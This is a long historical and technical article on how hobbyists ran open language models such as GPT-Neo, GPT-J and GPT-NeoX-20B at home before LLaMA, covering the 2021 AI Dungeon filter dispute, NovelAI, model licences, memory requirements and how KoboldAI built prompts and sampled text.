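# Running open language models at home before LLaMA: GPT-J, KoboldAI and NovelAI, 2021 to February 2023

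## Why AI Dungeon players looked for other models

People were running language models on home computers well before February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, the model family that made the practice popular. Many of these early hobbyists came from the text game AI Dungeon, whose players fell out with its makers in April 2021 over a content filter and who was allowed to read their private stories.

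A language model is a program that continues a text. It reads the text as a string of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), predicts a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats. The predictions depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers it learned in training. The larger models of 2021 had billions of them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, which changes the weights slightly. For example, a model trained on web pages of every kind starts to sound like a fantasy novel after fine-tuning on fantasy fiction.

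Anyone with a model's weights and a strong enough computer can run it. Most people in 2021 instead used hosted models, which run on a company's servers. The user's text goes to those servers over the internet, and the continuation comes back. A local model runs on the user's own machine, so the text never has to leave it. Some AI Dungeon players had tried both kinds before the trouble started, though probably few of them thought of the models as hosted or local.

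### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, wrote the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. He had recently taken up Dungeons & Dragons and wanted a computer to play the dungeon master, the person who decides what happens next. This version used a small GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, with 117 million weights, and its stories made little sense. In November 2019 OpenAI published the 1.5 billion weights of the full model, which it had previously withheld for fear of misuse. According to the online history *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, Walton fine-tuned this model on multiple-choice stories from ChooseYourStory.com and replaced the game's menu of options with a box where players could type anything.

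Walton gave the code away through Google Colab, which lets people run demanding programs on Google's machines, and 100,000 people played in the first week, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Every new session copied about five gigabytes of model files from one server to another, which cost 30 or 40 cents. The bill reached $50,000 in three days, and Walton took the game offline. Within days, he and some fans had moved the files to a torrent, a system in which users copy files from one another. Players with the technical skill could therefore run AI Dungeon at home in December 2019, sixteen months before they had a grievance that gave them reason to. Most players didn't need to, because Walton soon founded a company, Latitude, which ran the game on its own servers and sold subscriptions.

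GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, which OpenAI did not publish. Customers paid to send text to OpenAI and get a continuation back. In July 2020 Latitude put a fine-tuned GPT-3 into the game for paying players under the name Dragon. Latitude's *Dragon Model Upgrade* promised stories that held together over hundreds of actions. In WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), one veteran player called the jump in storytelling "heavenly".

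It also gave a second company, OpenAI, some control over the game. People had begun to use the game as a cheap way to try GPT-3, and Walton (2020) explained that August that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2 instead, "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API". (An API lets one program send requests to another.) However, WIRED reported that Latitude was exempt from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that OpenAI required most of its customers to run.

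Adult fiction predated that exemption but flourished under it. Within days of the game's launch in December 2019, Walton was dealing with complaints about sexual content that players had not asked for. In the first months, players also reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode". In February 2021, Walton told the magazine Utah Business that the company was less interested in clamping down than in letting users avoid what they didn't want to see.

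### April to August 2021

OpenAI and Latitude gave different accounts of how that policy ended. OpenAI told WIRED that in April 2021 a new monitoring system had revealed players typing words that led the game to generate stories of sexual encounters involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Latitude later wrote in *OpenAI and Filters* that it had learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and had raised the issue with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. The companies agreed that the material existed and had to stop, but agreed less on how to stop it. Latitude wrote that it could either build its own filter in a very short time or use OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether, and that "the risk of getting shut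 down was real".

Latitude built its own filter and switched on a test version on 26 April without telling anyone. Some players began to get the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of their stories. According to Utah Business, they worked out for themselves which topics triggered it. Latitude published an explanation the next day and conceded that it should have warned people.

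The filter blocked harmless text and missed passages it should have caught. A mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it. One player told VICE (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*) that in a story whose main character was a mother, the filter would not let the game mention her children, even to have her hug them goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of passages it had missed. Walton told VICE that the wrongful flags were errors and that the company was working on them.

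Judging by the coverage, players minded these errors less than the fact that people read flagged stories, as Latitude intended. Latitude explained on its Discord server that a moderator would stop reading if a story had been wrongly flagged. If the flag seemed right, staff might also read the user's other stories, including private ones. Walton said this happened in very few cases. Latitude had 20 people, and OpenAI, the only supplier of its best model, had just made an urgent demand. It is not obvious what else would have satisfied OpenAI, and Latitude later wrote that OpenAI had required the manual review.

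Few of the players reporters quoted objected to the ban itself. One who had written more than a million words with the game told WIRED that he or she understood policing public content but saw reading private fiction as a betrayal. Another argued on Discord that a rule everyone accepts makes it easier to introduce more arbitrary ones later. A third, who used the game to work through having been sexually abused as a child, told VICE that the change was like finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom". The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 in about three weeks.

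Players learned on 28 April that outsiders could also have read their stories. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), by a security researcher who went by AetherDevSecOps, reported that a flaw had exposed unpublished adventures from as far back as December 2019. The researcher had found the flaw once before, and Latitude had fixed it. After finding it again on 18 April, the researcher told Latitude the next day and waited to publish until the company had fixed it again. Before that fix, the researcher downloaded every adventure that players had created over four days to measure how many contained sexual words. The researcher removed duplicates and kept at most five adventures per user, which left 188,000. Players had typed at least one purely sexual word in 31.4% of them. With a wider list of not-safe-for-work words, the share was 46.3%.

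The researcher called both figures lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. The figures show how sensitive the data was, but they do not support the report's remark that "almost half of the userbase" wrote such stories, since the researcher counted adventures rather than users and a single user could supply up to five. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms the flaw and says that, as far as the company knows, nobody else exploited it. Latitude also admitted that it had taken too long to tell its players.

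On 27 May Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 clippings from AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at a firm called Taskup, who was labelling text to help OpenAI get better at detecting sexual content involving children. OpenAI had sent samples to its labelling vendor, which used Taskup. The contractor also claimed to have details that would identify one player, but never published them. Latitude wrote that OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission, and blamed its own slow disclosure on cautious lawyers and on OpenAI's right to approve what it said. By this account, the stories had passed through four companies, and the players had dealt only with Latitude. The account is Latitude's own and reports OpenAI's findings second-hand.

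The arrangement held until mid-August, when Latitude announced a compromise, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. The game would no longer block player input that set off OpenAI's filter but would send it to one of Latitude's own models, which would reply more slowly. Latitude also stopped manually reviewing stories that month, having accepted that doing so was an invasion of privacy.

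Latitude later admitted that its first filter could ban players automatically, and that some of those it banned had done nothing wrong. Community members had found unsafe text in the data on which Latitude had fine-tuned its model, so Latitude removed the text and trained a new model. Latitude wrote that it then found that OpenAI's base model (the general model underneath the fine-tuning) also contained unsafe data. The game therefore kept producing forbidden passages, and some players lost their accounts over sentences the model had written. Only Latitude has described what was in OpenAI's model, but its claim is consistent with a study that Suchin Gururangan of the University of Washington described to WIRED. Researchers prompted five language models with text from the web, and all five could produce toxic text.

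### Another company, or no company

Dissatisfied players could switch to a rival hosted service or run a model on their own computer. A hosted service needed only a browser and a subscription, but players had to trust a new company with the same kind of stories. Running a model locally meant that no company could read, filter or lose the text, though it required a good graphics card and some patience. Players who chose this option could use KoboldAI, a free program that began as an imitation of AI Dungeon's interface.

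Neither would have been much use without open weights, which anyone may download. In March 2021, a month before the filter test, a volunteer research group called EleutherAI had published GPT-Neo, a small model in the style of GPT-3. A rival service built on GPT-Neo did not need OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI could not make demands of it.

That service was NovelAI, started by a small group of enthusiasts who had a working prototype within two days, according to a customer profile by its cloud supplier, CoreWeave. They launched the project on 28 April 2021, the day the security report came out, but there was not yet a product to use. Utah Business reported that the project's Discord server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days, and noted about three weeks after the filter test that NovelAI had not yet reached its alpha stage.

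The paid beta opened in mid-June. Some accounts give the 15th, while NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 16 June at 10 a.m. Pacific time. The beta began with Calliope, NovelAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights. Sigurd followed a day later, at first only for the most expensive subscription. It was a version of GPT-J, EleutherAI's new model with six billion weights, fine-tuned on novels and short stories. Players could load their old story files and carry on where they had stopped. CoreWeave quotes a user who was glad to have "reconnected" with a character from an earlier adventure.

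NovelAI's main response to the events of April was encryption. The user's browser encrypts each story before sending it to NovelAI's servers for storage, and the company holds no key. A user who resets a forgotten password loses the stored stories, which is fairly good evidence that the company cannot read them. But the model can only continue unencrypted text, so whenever the user asks for the next passage, the relevant part of the story goes to the servers over a secure connection and is processed unencrypted. NovelAI states this openly and says that it neither stores nor logs that text. Players had to trust the company on this point, which only a local model would have made unnecessary. CoreWeave's phrase "the privacy of full encryption" blurs the difference between stored stories and text being processed.

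NovelAI built on public weights but, like AI Dungeon, kept its own fine-tuned models private. Subscribers who disliked a later change could download the original GPT-J, but not Sigurd, NovelAI's fine-tuned version. They still had more choice than with GPT-3, which they could not download at all. NovelAI also suffered a breach in October 2022 in which its source code leaked.

By October 2021 NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers, according to CoreWeave, which used these numbers to advertise its own services. They are the best available measure of the migration, but not a very good one, because nobody counted how many players left AI Dungeon or where they went. Some of NovelAI's users had surely never played AI Dungeon, some people must have paid for both, and no company's statistics included players who ran a model at home. AI Dungeon did not lose all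 its players. In May 2021 OpenAI's website still listed it as having more than 20,000 players a day, but that figure can't usefully be compared with registrations and may well date from before the revolt.

### AI Dungeon leaves OpenAI

Like its former customers, Latitude eventually turned to alternatives to OpenAI's models. Under the compromise of August 2021, it was already sending some players' requests to models it controlled. In December, Walton told The Verge that the company would probably host most of its models itself, including some from open-source projects, and that the gap between those projects and OpenAI would close soon (*AI Dungeon's creator Latitude launches new Voyage game platform*, 2021).

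Latitude probably moved free players to GPT-J in the last months of 2021, or in the first weeks of 2022 at the latest. Its *What is Griffin?* identifies Griffin, the model open to every player, as the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, which dates from June 2021. A roadmap that Latitude posted at the end of "a rollercoaster of a year" lists "New Griffin (a fine-tuned GPT-J model)" among the things it had shipped in the past few months. CoreWeave, which supplied the servers, described AI Dungeon as moving its live traffic to GPT-J when that was still EleutherAI's largest model, so before February 2022. The Verge still described the free game as GPT-2 in mid-December, but the reporter may have been using an old description.

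Cost and speed were also motives, along with the dispute over the filter. CoreWeave wrote that Walton had run into "huge frustrations with planning, costs and latency" with GPT-3, and that moving to its servers cut costs by 75% and waiting time by half. CoreWeave was promoting its own service, but a model with six billion weights is far cheaper to run than one with 175 billion, and Latitude offered Griffin for free.

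Latitude later changed the supplier of Dragon, the paid model, as well. Its page *What is Dragon?* describes a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21. OpenAI's models eventually returned to the game through Microsoft's servers, and Latitude's *What is ChatGPT through Microsoft Azure?* assured players that no data would go back to OpenAI. Before these changes, in early 2022, a free player of AI Dungeon, a NovelAI subscriber using Sigurd and a hobbyist with a large enough graphics card could already all be writing with models derived from GPT-J.

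## The open models and the memory they needed

EleutherAI followed GPT-Neo and GPT-J with a larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in 2022. Most of the other models people tried at home before LLaMA came from Meta. All of them were base models. A hobbyist could run one quickly only if it fit in a graphics card's memory, which ruled out most of the better ones.

### EleutherAI, the Pile and GPT-Neo

In the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, some members of a Discord server began half-jokingly discussing building their own. One of them, Connor Leahy, still had free access to Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, from an earlier project with GPT-2. They soon opened a separate server. Analytics India Magazine dates the project to 3 July 2020 and names Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black as its founders. The group first called itself LibreAI, then EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek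 for liberty. EleutherAI (2021) wrote a year later that the members "didn't actually expect to get very far" but had nothing better to do at the height of a pandemic.

OpenAI had not released the text on which it trained GPT-3, so EleutherAI collected its own and called it the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) described more than 800 GB of mostly English text from 22 sources. The largest was a cleaned-up selection of web pages. The others included medical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles, chat logs and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

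Books3 was probably the important part of the Pile for people who wanted stories. It contained about 100 GB of fiction and non-fiction copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues wanted books partly for "coherent storytelling" and gave them extra weight, so one pass through the Pile included one and a half passes through Books3. Books3 and two smaller book collections made up 15% of the training mix. Training on the Pile therefore exposed a model to a lot of fiction before any hobbyist fine-tuned it.

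EleutherAI trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on the Pile. The group saw them as practice for something far larger and left the finished weights on its hard drives for months before publishing them on 21 March 2021. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial. EleutherAI had expected little interest in such small models, but people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in the first few months.

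### GPT-J

CoreWeave had promised graphics cards for EleutherAI's larger project, GPT-NeoX, but a worldwide shortage delayed them. In the meantime, EleutherAI had TPUs to spare. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed using them for a medium-sized model and planned its design, and Ben Wang wrote the code. They released GPT-J in early June 2021.

GPT-J is a transformer, like all the other models discussed here. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. It compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each earlier one, and the better they match, the more of that earlier token's "value" it mixes in. The feed-forward part works on each token separately.

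These dimensions account for nearly all of the model's 6.05 billion weights. In each layer, attention uses four tables of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and the feed-forward part uses two of 4,096 × 16,384, for a total of about 201 million. The 28 layers together have about 5.6 billion. Most of the remaining weights are in the tables that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. The context window holds 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 English words, so earlier parts of a long story drop out unless the player or the program puts them back.

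Wang and Komatsuzaki mostly copied the design of a GPT-3 model of similar size, with two notable changes. One was how the model represents word order. Attention alone ignores the positions of tokens, so it would process "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" in much the same way. Earlier GPT models learned a separate list of numbers for each position and added it to the numbers representing the token. GPT-J uses rotary position embedding, which Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) also adopted and explained in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. This method takes the numbers in a query or key two at a time, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position m is rotated by mθ and a key at position n by nθ. Rotating both by the same amount doesn't change how well they match, so the match depends on the difference, (m −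 n)θ. The model therefore gets the distance between two tokens directly instead of having to learn it for every pair of positions. Different pairs of numbers rotate at different speeds, so that some register small distances and others large ones. GPT-J rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers in each of its 16 attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel. Komatsuzaki credited the method with "slightly better performance".

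The other change made training faster. GPT-3 runs the two parts of each layer in sequence, so the feed-forward part works on the result of attention:

h = x + Attention(N(x)), then output = h + FeedForward(N(h))

Here x is what enters the layer, and N is a step that rescales the numbers. GPT-J computes both parts from the same input and adds the results:

output = x + Attention(N(x)) + FeedForward(N(x))

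This helps because a large model has to be split across many chips during training. After each part, the chips must stop and combine their partial results. When the parts run in parallel, the chips do this once per layer instead of twice. The drawback is that the feed-forward part can't use attention's output until the next layer. Black and colleagues reported that the change raised training speed by 15%, and that the model seemed to learn just as well in early training.

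The training run took about five weeks on a TPU v3-256 pod, a cluster that Google lent for free. GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens, roughly one pass through the Pile with the extra weighting. Komatsuzaki noted that it processed slightly more tokens per second than GPT-Neo 2.7B had on the same hardware, despite having more than twice as many weights.

EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, compares GPT-J with the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. OpenAI never confirmed their sizes, but Black and colleagues put Babbage at 1.3 billion weights, Curie at 6.7 billion and Davinci at 175 billion.

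| Model | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 50.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 62.4% | 59.0% | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| **GPT-J 6B** | **69.7%** | **65.3%** | **66.1%** | **76.5%** |
| GPT-3 Curie | 69.3% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 75% | 72% | 78% | 80% |

In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In WinoGrande, it chooses which of two things a sentence refers to. In HellaSwag, it chooses the continuation that makes the most sense, and in PIQA, it chooses how to do something in the physical world. Guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on HellaSwag.

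GPT-J performed about as well as Curie. It scored 2.4 points lower on HellaSwag in this table, but Black and colleagues, who evidently scored that test differently, put it slightly ahead, 51.8% to 50.5%. All of these scores may be a little too high, because neither EleutherAI nor OpenAI had removed every test question from its training text. The scores are now only of historical interest, since the largest open-weight models of 2026 have a trillion weights or more, over 150 times as many as GPT-J.

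Davinci was still well ahead, scoring 12 points higher on HellaSwag. A player who left AI Dungeon's Dragon for GPT-J probably gave up some quality. None of these tests measured whether a story still made sense after fifty turns, which players would have wanted to know.

In the sample outputs that Komatsuzaki published, GPT-J continued a list of fun facts about geese by writing that they are "the biggest birds of prey in the world" and can fly at 1,000 miles per hour. Its attempt to prove a simple theorem read like a proof but did not work. Invented facts matter less in a fantasy story than in an encyclopaedia, which may be part of why game players got so much out of models like this. The model card included a warning that GPT-J had not been fine-tuned for "writing genre prose", but NovelAI and hobbyists soon fine-tuned it for that purpose.

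EleutherAI released GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone could change it and sell the result. At first the weights came in a form meant for Wang's own code. NovelAI, which was selling subscriptions to Sigurd, helped convert them for Transformers, a widely used software library from the company Hugging Face. This made the original model easier for others to use for free. The upload history in EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* (2021) shows that kurumuz, NovelAI's project lead, put the weights on Hugging Face's site on 5 August 2021.

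### GPT-NeoX-20B and Fairseq Dense

Few open models were larger than GPT-J. Black and colleagues listed the ones they knew of, including Megatron, an 11-billion-weight model whose published code they could not get to work. Fairseq Dense 13B, the largest of a set of models that Meta's researchers had recently released, was the most useful to storytellers. NovelAI built its Euterpe model on it in January 2022.

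EleutherAI's next model, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in February. CoreWeave supplied the graphics cards free of charge, and in return EleutherAI promised to thank the company "very loudly" and publish the weights. EleutherAI had hoped to match the full GPT-3 but got as far as 20 billion weights. Training took 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, on 96 Nvidia A100 data-centre cards and covered about 470 billion tokens of the Pile. EleutherAI (2022) announced the model but held back the download for seven days as a thank-you to its donors. The weights went online on 9 February under the Apache 2.0 licence.

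The model had 44 layers of width 6,144 and nearly the same design as GPT-J. The team had meant the two parallel parts of each layer to share one rescaling step, as in GPT-J, but through an oversight the code gave each part its own, and they noticed too late to start again. Black and colleagues reported the mistake and found that it made no difference in tests on small models.

GPT-NeoX-20B had more than three times as many weights as GPT-J and beat it by modest margins on most language tests. It scored 72.0% on LAMBADA against GPT-J's 68.3%, and 53.5% on HellaSwag against 51.8%. It did much better at recalling facts, scoring 25.9% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, against GPT-J's 17.0%. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where it added two-digit numbers correctly 57% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-J and 2.5% for Curie.

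GPT-NeoX-20B did better than Fairseq 13B on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four. One of the four was HellaSwag, where Black and colleagues found the shortfall "largely inexplicable". That test involves choosing a plausible next sentence, so it is arguably the closest of the 32 to storytelling. Based on the scores alone, a hobbyist who could run either model had no obvious reason to prefer the larger one for fiction.

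### Meta's OPT and its licence

In May 2022 Meta published a family of models called OPT, for Open Pre-trained Transformer. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists nine sizes, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, with the largest the same size as GPT-3. Meta trained that one on 992 A100s, ten times as many as EleutherAI had used. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team published its logbook of the problems.

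On 16 standard tests given without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 and did worse on three. Results on the other three were too erratic to support much of a conclusion. OPT's training text combined news, web pages, books, Reddit discussions and selected parts of the Pile. Zhang and colleagues left out Books3, so OPT was probably trained on less published fiction than GPT-J.

OPT was only partly open. On 3 May Meta publicly released seven models of up to 30 billion weights and promised a 66-billion-weight model soon. Access to the largest, OPT-175B, required an application. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) offered it to academic researchers, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industry laboratories, so people who wanted it for text adventures did not qualify.

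The same licence applied to every size of OPT. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed use "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It ruled out commercial and production use, military and nuclear work, surveillance and biometric processing. Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice. The commercial ban also covered modified versions and "any data produced by the Software", which on a plain reading meant that a writer could not sell a story written with OPT. Playing a game for fun was not obviously research, though there is no sign that Meta ever pursued a hobbyist over it.

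Apache 2.0 let NovelAI and Latitude build paid products on GPT-J, which OPT's license would not have allowed. Hugging Face at first labelled the 30-billion-parameter OPT model as MIT-licensed, and corrected the label only after a user asked about it in the forum thread *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

### Which models fitted at home

To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the graphics card's own memory, called VRAM. The card uses nearly all of the model's weights for every token it produces, and fetching them from elsewhere in the computer takes far longer than the calculation.

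Training programs often store each weight in 32 bits (four bytes), but half precision uses 16 bits (two bytes) with little effect on the generated text. At half precision, GPT-J's 6.05 billion weights take up 12.1 GB, which is also the total size of the files in EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b*. A 20-billion-weight model needs about 40 GB, and OPT-175B needs about 350 GB.

Attention needs further space. Each new token's query has to be compared with the keys of all the tokens before it, so programs keep the old keys and values in a cache instead of computing them again each time. For GPT-J with a full context window, the cache holds:

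2 (a key and a value) × 28 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2,048 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 0.94 GB

That figure is for one text, but players often asked for several alternative continuations at once so they could pick the best, and each could need its own cache. Four caches would bring GPT-J's memory use to nearly 16 GB. The same formula gives a cache of 2.2 GB per text for GPT-NeoX-20B and 9.7 GB for OPT-175B.

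Early users' experience agrees with this arithmetic. *Setting Up Local GPT-J6B With KoboldAI on Windows* (Jaxanon, 2021), a guide last updated less than two weeks after GPT-J came out, gave "a bare minimum" of about 12 GB for one continuation of a short text. A full context window and several continuations took more than 16 GB, and Windows used another 1 or 2 GB. The guide recommended an RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, with 24 GB.

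Hardly anyone had an RTX 3090. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, surveys its users' computers every month, and its users were the sort of people who played AI Dungeon. In September 2021 only 0.42% of them had the card, according to KommandoTech's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). TechSpot's *Latest Steam survey shows gains all around for Ampere* called it "expensive and elusive" that autumn. The most common card was the GTX 1060, which had at most 6 GB of memory and an 8% share in Notebookcheck's *GeForce RTX 30 series peppers latest Steam hardware survey*. TechSpot reported that the GTX 1650, a budget card with 4 GB, overtook it in November 2022.

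The table shows the least graphics hardware that could hold each model whole, with room for the cache and for Windows.

| Model | Weights in half precision | Hardware of 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 2.6 GB | GTX 1060 (6 GB) |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, OPT 2.7B | 5.4 GB | RTX 3070 (8 GB) |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.1 GB | RTX 3090 (24 GB) |
| OPT 6.7B | 13.4 GB | RTX 3090 (24 GB) |
| Fairseq Dense 13B, OPT 13B | 26 GB | two RTX 3090s |
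| GPT-NeoX-20B | 40 GB | two RTX 3090s |
| OPT 30B | 60 GB | three RTX 3090s |
| OPT 175B | 350 GB | sixteen V100s (data-centre cards) |

GPT-J was slightly too big for the RTX 3060, a mid-range card with 12 GB of memory that more than twice as many Steam users owned. The model's weights would just about fit, because card makers count in slightly larger gigabytes, but that left no room for Windows and a story of any length. Nvidia's 2021 desktop gaming range had no card between the RTX 3060 and the RTX 3090 with more than 12 GB.

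Nearly everyone lacked the hardware to run GPT-NeoX-20B. Black and colleagues recommended two RTX 3090 Tis or a single A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who would have loved to use OPT-175B but said that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model".

Only GPT-Neo and the smallest versions of OPT fitted entirely in the graphics memory of an ordinary gaming computer. Anyone who wanted to run GPT-J without buying an RTX 3090 had to use a bigger card over the internet or keep part of the model outside the graphics card, which made it run more slowly.

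## How KoboldAI ran and adapted the models

KoboldAI, the free alternative to AI Dungeon, lets the user pick a model from a menu, then loads it and shows the story in a web browser. It has no model of its own. Its creator goes by The Gantian. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates the public code repository to 2 May 2021, six days after Latitude switched on the AI Dungeon filter.

The notes for the 16 May version give the program's purpose as a "smoother, web-based UI experience" than the existing command-line programs (KoboldAI, 2021). The early notes don't mention the filter, but the program was probably intended for AI Dungeon players, because it had an Import button for AI Dungeon stories. A player first ran a separate tool that logged in to AI Dungeon and saved all their adventures to a file. KoboldAI then listed the adventures, and the player chose one to continue.

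KoboldAI could also connect to hosted models, which, unlike the local ones, required sending the player's text to an outside service. The first was a paid service called InferKit, and on 22 May KoboldAI added OpenAI's models. A player who left AI Dungeon and chose OpenAI's models would still send every story to the company whose demands had led to the filter.

### One turn of a story

Suppose a player is several thousand words into a fantasy story and types "You open the iron door." GPT-J can take in only 2,048 tokens, so the program has to decide which text the model gets. KoboldAI's *api documentation* gives the order in which it puts the pieces together:

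1. The memory, which holds notes that should always be there, such as who the hero is.
2. Any world info entries that are active. Each entry has a keyword, and the program includes the entry when the keyword turns up in the last few actions.
3. The recent story, with the author's note inserted. The note is a short hint about style or mood.
4. The player's new text.

AI Dungeon had the same tools. According to AI Dungeon's *What is Memory?*, the author's note went a few sentences before the end, where it presumably had more influence than at the top.

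The reply has to fit in the context window too. If the player wants 80 tokens of new text, and the memory takes 200 tokens, world info 150, the author's note 30 and the player's new line 8, then 1,580 tokens, or a little under 1,200 words, are left for the story. Anything older has to go in the memory or world info for the model to see it.

The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random according to them, and repeats the process until the reply is long enough. Players could ask for several replies and choose one, try again, or rewrite any line, including the model's. Version 1.17, from around the start of 2022, also let them run small scripts that changed the scores. One of the scripts that came with KoboldAI let players ban words of their own choosing.

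Small models easily got stuck in loops. Once a phrase had appeared twice, the same phrase could become the most likely continuation. The repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. The Transformers library, which KoboldAI used to run local models, divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it, so a penalty of 1 does nothing. If two tokens both score 6 and one has already appeared, a penalty of 1.1 cuts that token's score to 5.45, which makes it 1.7 times less likely than the other. A penalty of 2.0 cuts it to 3, which makes it 20 times less likely.

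KoboldAI recommended a repetition penalty of 2.0 for its fine-tuned models with 2.7 billion weights, but only 1.2 for Adventure 6B and 1.1 for Skein 6B, two fine-tuned versions of GPT-J. It gave no reason. The larger models probably looped less, and a heavy penalty also does harm because it applies to "the", commas and the hero's name as well as to looping phrases. Another likely reason is that the models' scores have no fixed zero, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the penalty's effect. The same setting can therefore be much more severe in one model than in another, and the gap between 2.0 and 1.1 doesn't show how much more the smaller models repeated themselves.

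Before version 1.17, KoboldAI's repetition penalty applied to all the text sent to the model, so it could discourage the model from using the name of a character last mentioned a thousand words earlier. From version 1.17, the penalty covered only the last 512 tokens by default, and players could make it stronger for more recent tokens.

### GPT-J at home in June 2021

The guide that Jaxanon last updated on 16 June shows how much work GPT-J took to run in its first days. The Transformers library could not load the model yet, so users had to install finetuneanon's unofficial modified copy, which treated GPT-J as an unusual GPT-Neo. They also needed the weights in a single file of just over 12 GB. They could convert the published files themselves or download Jaxanon's converted copy. Jaxanon recommended the first option to "smart people who don't trust random downloads", which was sensible because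 model files in this format can run code when opened.

The remaining files came from GPT-Neo. The user put everything in one folder, started KoboldAI and chose "Custom Neo" from the menu. Besides the large graphics card, loading the weights required 13 GB of system RAM on top of what Windows used.

On an RTX 3090, a reply of 60 tokens took at least six seconds with a full context window. That is at most ten tokens, or about seven words, a second. The top speed is faster than most people read, so the game was playable on that card. Jaxanon still called the method a "jury-rigged hack" and told readers to throw it away once official support arrived. KoboldAI added that support in version 1.17, which let players download GPT-J from the program's menu and gave Windows users an installer that required no separate setup.

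### Fitting a model on a smaller card

A player with an ordinary graphics card could keep part of the model on it and the rest in the computer's main memory. In May 2021, arrmansa published *Gpt-Neo-Limited-Vram-Cuda*, code that ran GPT-Neo on a 6 GB card by copying the weights to it in pieces. VE FORBRYDERNE, one of KoboldAI's main contributors, built a version of this into the program. When loading a model, the player chose how many layers to put on the card.

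Each of GPT-J's 28 layers has about 201 million weights, which take up 0.40 GB at half precision. Putting 14 layers on an 8 GB graphics card uses 5.6 GB and leaves about 2.4 GB for Windows, the cache and the few weights outside the layers. That is tight, but a player who ran out of room could move another layer or two to main memory.

arrmansa's method was slow because the computer had to copy the missing layers to the card again for every token. At the 5.3 GB per second arrmansa measured, copying the other 14 layers takes just over a second per token, so a 60-token reply takes about a minute, compared with six seconds on an RTX 3090. The connection could in theory carry 16 GB per second, which would cut the wait to about 20 seconds. These are estimates, but arrmansa's tests with GPT-Neo also suggested that copying was the bottleneck. Cutting the model into 32 pieces instead of two raised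 the running time only from 85 seconds to 105.

From version 1.17, players could split a model across several graphics cards of the same make. Those with no suitable card could use the main processor, but the software did not support half precision there, so GPT-J needed about 24 GB of main memory. In the forum thread *Memory use of GPT-J-6B*, a helper warned that running the model this way would take a very long time.

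Another solution was to store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. Around the end of 2021, a group called hivemind uploaded an 8-bit version of GPT-J, *gpt-j-6B-8bit*, which took up 6.18 GB. It fit on the 12 GB RTX 3060, for which the half-precision model was slightly too large.

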